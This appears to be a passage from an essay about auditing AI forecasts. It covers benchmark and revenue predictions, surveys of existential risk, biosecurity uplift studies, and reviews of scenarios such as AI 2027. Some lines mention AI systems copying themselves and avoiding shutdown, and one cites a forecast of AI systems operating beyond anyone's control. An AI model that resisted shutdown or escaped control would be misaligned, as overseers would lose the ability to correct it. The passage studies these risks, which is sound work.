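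Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about the longer term. So far, the institute's summaries of the fourth and eighth surveys have compared individual forecasts with outcomes but have not scored the whole panel. These comparisons are useful, but they may favour surprising outcomes, as the old studies of transport failures did, because those are the most worth writing about.

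Checking early adds to the problem, because several of these questions are about the best result any model achieves by a certain date. As with the AI Impacts milestones, a check before that date can only show that a forecast was too slow.

### Hedging between two trends

One reason Todd gives for expecting too little is uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last or return to the old one. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two paces, and the faster one continued.

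Suppose a capability will double every eight months if the old trend holds and every four months if a new one does. After 16 months it will have grown fourfold or sixteenfold. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely might say eightfold, which will be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend holds. Eightfold is still a reasonable central estimate if the stated range includes both 4 and 16. To tell whether the forecaster reasoned badly, an auditor needs the range as well as the median, and enough cases in which the trend could have gone either way.

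The other reason was that Todd misjudged gains in benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and reports that the forecasts then became more accurate.

Todd's five formal forecasts show why ranges are useful. Three outcomes were within the stated range or on course to be. The two clear misses were on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where Todd predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd's revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

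### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was much more bullish than the institute's panel.

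| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
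| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, the main coding benchmark, by seven points. Many expected scores to approach the maximum because AI companies compete openly on it. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

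The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so pooling the two groups cancelled out much of the error.

Respondents also underestimated revenue, forecasting just over half of the actual figure. This was partly because their starting point of $4.7 billion was outdated, as it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have given a forecast of roughly $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old data therefore explain about $6 billion of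 the $14 billion gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was closer to 4.8 times. Swedish auditors used the same kind of recalculation to find where their traffic forecasts had gone wrong, and it is possible here because the survey recorded respondents' starting figure.

Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure of. About 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, which is close to perfect calibration, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. The roughly 900 ranges covered only seven outcomes, so one or two different results could have changed the overall figure a lot.

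Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. Letting a company settle forecasts about itself is risky because it can change the definitions for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

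People who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 predicted the research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected a longer wait. As in the institute's tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term view to trust. AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026, but nobody can fully score it until the year ends.

### Was everyone too slow?

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 is too general, though the evidence for it is strong in mathematics and revenue. Superforecasters, experts and Todd all forecast too little progress in mathematics, and both superforecasters and AI Digest's bullish readers forecast too little revenue.

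Forecasters sometimes expected too much progress, even in mathematics. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from 15 forecasters was 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The best score was 40.7%. But in the summer of 2025, the panel badly underestimated progress on the same benchmark. This may be because people followed recent news, expecting too much just after o3's jump and too little after a few quieter months. An auditor who looked at only one of these groups would have found a bias in one direction and might have recommended a correction that made the next forecast worse.

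The misses are also less independent than they look. A model that gets better at reasoning will usually improve on FrontierMath, programming tests and METR's tasks together, and Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were quite correlated. One unexpected change can therefore make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, as the recession did for forecasts of traffic on American roads. Revenue adds more information because it also depends on customers, though they pay partly because the models have improved.

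The choice of questions matters too. People who write questions about benchmarks choose tests that AI has not yet mastered, and AI companies then work to master them, so fast progress is more likely on these tests than in the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Readers of AI Digest expected the public to worry about technology more than three times as much as it did. Other forecasts cannot be scored yet, such as the median expert's forecast that driverless cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

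The panel's questions for the end of 2026 offer a better test. Besides benchmarks, they cover the capacity of very large data centres, the value of AI companies per employee, and the share of technology companies' new hires who have little experience, which the median expert expected to stay near 7%. If the institute scores every question after December 31, it will be much clearer whether forecasters underestimated AI in general or mainly its test scores and sales.

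## Forecasts of AI risk

Researchers can score a forecast of a benchmark score or a company's revenue within a year or two, but they may be unable to score a forecast that AI will kill much of humanity by 2100 this century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly, because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

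### The 2022 estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for these probabilities anyway. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
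| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

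The makeup of the two groups may explain some of the gap. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) point out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The answer format also affects estimates of tiny probabilities. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants.

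The usual scoring rules also fail for forecasts of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that humanity can't learn from a mistake that ends it. An audit of extinction forecasts can take place only if people have survived, so whoever gave the lowest probability will have the best score in every audit. This gives forecasters who want the best score a reason to report 0% whatever they believe.

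For dates after 2030, the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The top 20% of AI experts on this measure put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall, but that top group was only five people. Superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than experts did. Hadshar notes that this may be because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. The method also can't detect an error that everybody shares. For example, Danish road planners after the oil crises could probably have predicted each other's forecasts very well, even though those forecasts were wrong.

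### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 answered questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So this tournament isn't evidence that the best forecasters think AI is safe, or that they are worried about it. But the finding doesn't show that the two groups' estimates are equally good, or that skill makes no difference over long periods.

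The study could also have missed a real relationship between skill and beliefs about risk. With 38 questions, luck affects everyone's accuracy score. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so the researchers might well have missed one that small. Other research doesn't settle the matter. The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

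Superforecasters expected less progress on the AI questions than occurred. They may therefore underestimate the danger too, but a survey after the tournament suggests that this explains only a small part of the gap between their risk forecasts and those of experts. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts who answered said 2%, or 6% on the same assumption. Assuming arrival by 2070 therefore narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists, which no benchmark question tests.

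### Why rare events give little evidence

Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe favours the second forecaster, but only slightly, because both expected a quiet year. After *n* quiet years, the evidence favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of

(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

which grows by less than 1% a year. The last column of this table shows how sure of the lower figure somebody should be who began by thinking the two equally likely.

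| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the risk is 1% a year | Chance if it is 0.1% a year | Confidence in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 94% |

It takes 299 years without a catastrophe to reject the 1% estimate at the usual statistical standard, and about 326 to be 95% sure of the lower one. A single catastrophe is ten times as likely under the higher estimate, so it would offset the evidence from about 254 years without one. The table assumes that the risk stays constant for centuries, but AI systems change every few months.

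One uneventful year therefore disproves few forecasts of AI risk. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 a group of AI systems would be operating beyond anyone's control, including the US military's. Cotra added that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen.

Mixing rare events with ordinary questions can also hide who is good at forecasting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but is no better than chance on the coin flips scores 0.125, while one who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips scores about 0.10. Evaluators who want to know who understands rare risks therefore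 have to score those questions separately.

### Near-term questions that would change minds

One way to get evidence sooner is to find questions that close in a few years and would shift people's long-run estimates once answered. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

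The participants also proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates the most on average. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

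That seems very little, but nobody should expect much from a single question. The study gives an example of a fairly informative one. A person who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If they expect that average to be different, they should change their estimate now. A forecaster might change their estimate dramatically if the answer were yes, but still think they probably won't have to.

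The study also found that AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities made poor cruxes. Forecasters score those subjects most often, so even a long record of benchmark forecasts may never help much in judging who is right about risk. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

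The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and found those worried about AI through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Experts in general probably disagree less. Most of the questions close in 2030. The institute leaves open how far the more accurate side should then be trusted about 2100. But participants said in advance how much some answers would change their views, so an auditor can at least check whether their views change as much as they said.

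### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

Forecasters can also estimate how likely a disaster is if some earlier event happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, but said it would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

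Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts had predicted a future date for something that had already happened, much as AI researchers had done with poker.

One person's estimates of 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability are consistent only if they give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. After o3 passed the test, the experts' real estimate may still have been below 1.5%. Someone who thinks a test is very hard will imagine that any AI able to pass it must be formidable in other ways too. If an AI passes early, they may decide instead that the test was easier than they thought, and raise their estimate by less.

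A second study shows why that caution was sensible. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (2026), had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks:

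| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

The trial is weaker evidence of how much AI helped than the table suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that only four of 77 people with the models and five of 76 without them succeeded. With so few successes, the data are compatible with any effect from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. That range includes the rough doubling that forecasters had expected. Their clearest error was in judging how hard the work is for beginners.

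Before the results came out, the forecasters had also said how different outcomes would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. When 65 of them learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial finds that language models raise the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster expects to increase their estimate to 0.7%. They forecast that if someone repeated the trial with the latest models, 7% of novices using them would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These success-rate forecasts can be scored within a few years, but the outbreak estimates will remain almost untestable.

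### Scoring smaller incidents

Smaller harms happen more often, so forecasts of them can be checked sooner, but it is hard to decide which events count. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the researcher William Marcellino predicted that 2026 would be the year of "a massive cybersecurity incident". The prediction doesn't define "massive" or include a probability, so nobody can score it.

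The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives an example of forecasters grading a vague result themselves. A year earlier, the report had predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks in September 2026, but the report found no attack that had triggered an emergency debate. A strict judge would have called the prediction a miss, but the report graded it "partial", which counts as half a hit in one of its two averages.

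The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had much better rules. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. A two-hour outage was enough, but a government, a security company or a similar body had to attribute the attack to a state, and pure espionage did not count. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened, so the Brier penalty was 0.0016. But that forecast was made just before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for an attack, so an auditor should score the forecasts from December 2025, when the question opened. A "no" also doesn't mean that AI played no part in serious attacks, since an attack that nobody traces to a state counts as "no".

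The closest equivalent for 2025 was the AI Digest survey's question about OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, but that measured what the company's models could do rather than any harm they had done.

Yearly totals avoid much of the argument over single incidents. The FBI reported losses of nearly $21 billion from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. The expert panel's median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey can be compared with a simple continuation of that trend:

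| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Trend since 2022 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even the forecast for rapid progress falls below the trend by 2031. If losses keep doubling every three years, the experts will have underestimated them, whatever the pace of AI progress. But the totals include every kind of cybercrime, so they don't measure how much of it AI caused.

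Small incidents may also be weak evidence about the largest risks. More effective fraud and an AI system that escapes human control could have quite different causes. If a forecaster has a good record on cybercrime, that should raise our trust in their forecasts of cyberattacks more than in their forecasts of extinction.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to take another route and so keep the road clear. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem with Covid-19 forecasts. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents a surge. Any single number the forecaster gives will then look wrong, because a forecast of 90% leads to distancing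 and no surge, while a forecast of 10% leads to no distancing and a surge.

A conditional forecast solves this. "There will be a surge without distancing and no surge with it" is correct whatever the government does. However, an auditor can check only the half that applies, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the other half. Suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of causing serious harm if the government allows its release, and none if the government blocks it. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier penalty of 0.25 after a release and zero after a block. A forecaster who claims that the chance of harm is 95% may frighten the government into blocking the model, and then nobody will test the 95%.

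Boeken and his colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward honesty in such cases. One remedy they describe is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker. A forecaster who scared the government into blocking a useful model would then receive a smaller reward.

Forecasters can also use the idea of a self-defeating warning to excuse any failed prediction. If they forecast a disaster that never came, they can always say that people heeded the warning.

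They can't fairly say this about an unconditional forecast, because it should already allow for how people will respond. Forecasters do take this into account. In the 22-person study, six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public starting to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. On the 2026 panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If forecasters misjudged the response, that is a forecasting error like any other.

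A forecaster who wants credit for a warning that people acted on has to write down the condition in advance, with a probability for each case. In the biosecurity study, for example, experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The forecast also needs a rule for partial measures, such as a screening law in only one large country. If the safeguards take effect, the auditor should score the 0.4% and record the 1.25% as untested, not as a success. The auditor should also publish how many of each person's forecasts went untested, since anyone can avoid being wrong by attaching conditions that never come true.

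## Scenarios and public predictions by named people and companies

Unlike tournament organisers, people who make public predictions about AI mostly don't decide in advance what will settle a question. Whoever grades the predictions later, often the forecaster, has to choose what counts as correct, how late a predicted event can happen and still count, and how to combine the results.

### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

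*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that readers could check.

Two of them, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded the 2025 part in February 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate a "pace of progress" multiplier for each numerical prediction. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept pace with the story, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the story had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so a simple calculation gives

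2 months / 6 months = 0.33

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as fast as the story said. Counting every prediction equally therefore gives computing power almost half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought computing power was a poor guide to what AI can do, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories.

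Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the seven computing predictions all have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have 0.5:

By single prediction: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73

By category: (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60

Both calculations are correct, and the authors preferred the one that made their story look worse. The choice shifts the projected date by 11 months. At a steady pace of 84% from April 2025, the leap to superintelligence that the story places in 2027 would begin in May 2027, compared with April 2028 at 58%.

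An error in a published graph led to another pair of scores. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the April 2025 model implied for a scenario this fast. Transport auditors score the forecast that decision makers had in front of them, and by that rule 0.66 is the right figure. The 1.04 is still useful for judging the model.

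For some predictions, the authors had to estimate the outcome too. They graded AI's effect on the speed of software research as behind pace, mainly because they now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. They judged most of the story's written predictions to be on pace but admitted that some were easy. The story's account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

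In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and a fuller update by August gave a range of 70% to 90%. Todd cites that range in calling the story one of the most accurate forecasts. Some of the improvement is real, since the largest AI company in the story earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, 71% more.

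However, the authors had also changed what they scored. They dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which included a bad miss on the coding test SWE-bench Verified (85% forecast, 74.5% achieved), and those for computing power in late 2025. Only scoring the old list again with the new data would show how much of the rise from 65% to 75% comes from faster progress. Their biggest error was on public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey question to measure it. They may be right, but forecasters rarely question a measure when it makes their forecasts look accurate.

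A pace below 100% doesn't show that the authors overestimated how fast AI would progress, because they expected events to run slower than their own story. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than a company's best engineers was 2030. A fair score would use those probabilities as well as the events in the story.

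### Outside reviews of the story

About a year after publication, a reader in Hamburg with no connection to the authors had sorted 53 predictions from the story into six groups. Fourteen were confirmed, three ahead of schedule, ten on track, four behind, 13 "emerging" and nine not yet testable. The reader's headline figure was 51%, but the same list supports very different ones:

| Rule | Score |
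|---|---|
| Count only confirmed predictions, out of all 53 | 26% |
| Count confirmed, ahead and on track, out of all 53 | 51% |
| The same, leaving out those not yet testable | 61% |
| The same, leaving out "emerging" ones as well | 87% |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) qualitatively compares the AI 2027 scenario with real events. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed forecasts to the original project, with later dates than the authors' own. Its reviewer found the parallels unnerving. In the scenario, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the company gives only a small group access to a later model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at finding security flaws for much the same reason, and Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations.

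The reviewer concedes that a story is hard to score, because nobody can measure how many of its details were right. Some matches are loose. In the story, "AI safety sympathizers" are sidelined or fired in May 2027. The review compares this to the US government's February 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which involved a different actor and a whole company instead of individuals. A long story has so many details that a willing reader will always find some that resemble the news. FutureSearch moved its own forecast for superhuman coding by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

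### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier success with "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay described chatbots, then models that write "notes to self" before answering, then groups of AI agents that check each other's work. It predicted that AI assistants would take off in 2026 but would not have affected economic growth by then. Kokotajlo goes through the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

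Its political forecasts held up less well. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the technical claims mostly came true but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, in which China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, whereas in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

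Kokotajlo's essay was plausibly more accurate about technology than politics, since technical trends are easier to extrapolate, but there were exceptions on both sides. It wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that AI agents would learn from games such as Diplomacy. It also foresaw American restrictions on chips for China, although it placed them two years too late. Kokotajlo says the effect of propaganda could be as large as predicted without anyone having noticed, which would make that prediction impossible to score.

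Kokotajlo also admits to some luck in getting the years right. People remember the essay because it did well, so it can't show how accurate such scenarios usually are. Measuring that would require collecting the scenarios people wrote in 2021, including the forgotten ones.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

The State of AI Report has a longer record. It makes up to ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The choice matters most for the latest predictions, from 2025, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. They score 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit.

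The authors publish each prediction's original wording and the reason for each verdict, so a sceptical reader can grade the predictions again. But they give no baseline. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concerned unlikely events. A score of 48% is excellent if a typical prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if it had a 60% chance. Readers could tell which if the authors had written down a probability for each prediction.

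The record allows a small test of Nardo's claim. With half credit counted, predictions about research made up to 2024 scored 63%, and those about geopolitics scored 38%. But only four predictions were about geopolitics, and the six about policy scored 67%. Together, these ten political predictions scored 55%, which is too close to 63% to show a real difference with so few cases.

Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The 2019 report graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction scores zero against its one-year deadline, whereas a pace multiplier would give it about 0.25 because the event took roughly four years instead of one.

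### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model can complete half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

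In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. On March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her earlier forecast already felt much too conservative, and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

The forecast had not failed yet, because twelve hours is only half of 24. Going back to doubling a little less than twice a year would have put the horizon at a little over 30 hours by the end of the year, inside Cotra's range, while doubling every four months would have put it near 70 hours. Cotra was therefore betting that the faster pace would last, and had good reason to, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

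Cotra's January forecast may never have a clear outcome. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR can measure without new tasks. An auditor should record Cotra's January and March forecasts separately, and shouldn't treat the March article as settling the January forecast.

### Amodei's 90% of code

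Like the promoters of railways and toll roads, the leaders of AI companies know their projects better than outsiders do, but they also need investors and political support, which bold forecasts help them win. They therefore have a motive for strategic misrepresentation, although this doesn't show that they slant their forecasts.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted at a Council on Foreign Relations event that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Amodei added that in 12 months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). No outcome could make the second statement false, because Amodei said "may". The deadline for the first was September 2025, but Amodei had not said whose code or how to count it.

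Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked it about seven months after the event. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. The table combines its estimates with Anthropic's later figure for merged code, which is code accepted into the company's shared codebase.

| Whose code, and what counts | AI's share | "90% by September 2025" |
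|---|---|---|
| All professional programmers | Probably lower than at Anthropic | Missed |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts used once | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Close |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Roughly right |

Amodei judged the prediction by a generous rule. In an interview that autumn, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams" when the interviewer asked about all code at the company. Most listeners in March would have understood something closer to the first or second row, and the prediction was wrong by either of those.

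Amodei's prediction missed by less than many people had expected. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in 15 months. Anthropic considers that figure conservative because it can't trace all the code its model wrote. In January 2026, some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*), though they may not be typical of their colleagues. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), by a blogger who had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was wrong only in putting it too simply.

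A more basic problem is that AI's share of code can be high without saving engineers any time. If engineers write as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many lines of throwaway code, AI's share is 90%, but the engineers have saved no time. Redwood guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

### Four dates for powerful AI

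In the same month, Anthropic (2025) told the US government when to expect "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment. In its formal submission, the company also asked for tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. The forecast therefore supported a request, as ridership forecasts do when cities apply for railway money.

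Anthropic and its chief executive gave four versions of the forecast:

| Where | Wording | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Later in the submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Practically never |
| Anthropic's web post about the submission | "we expect", in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Spring 2027 |
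| Amodei at the think tank event | Two, three or "maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent confidence" | March 2029 |

Anthropic's forecast is bold and comes due within months if quoted from the web post, but it is only a possibility if quoted from the submission. Amodei's version is the easiest to score because it includes a probability.

None of the four has failed yet. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures, which is some progress towards meeting the first part of the definition, but mathematics is only one discipline. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

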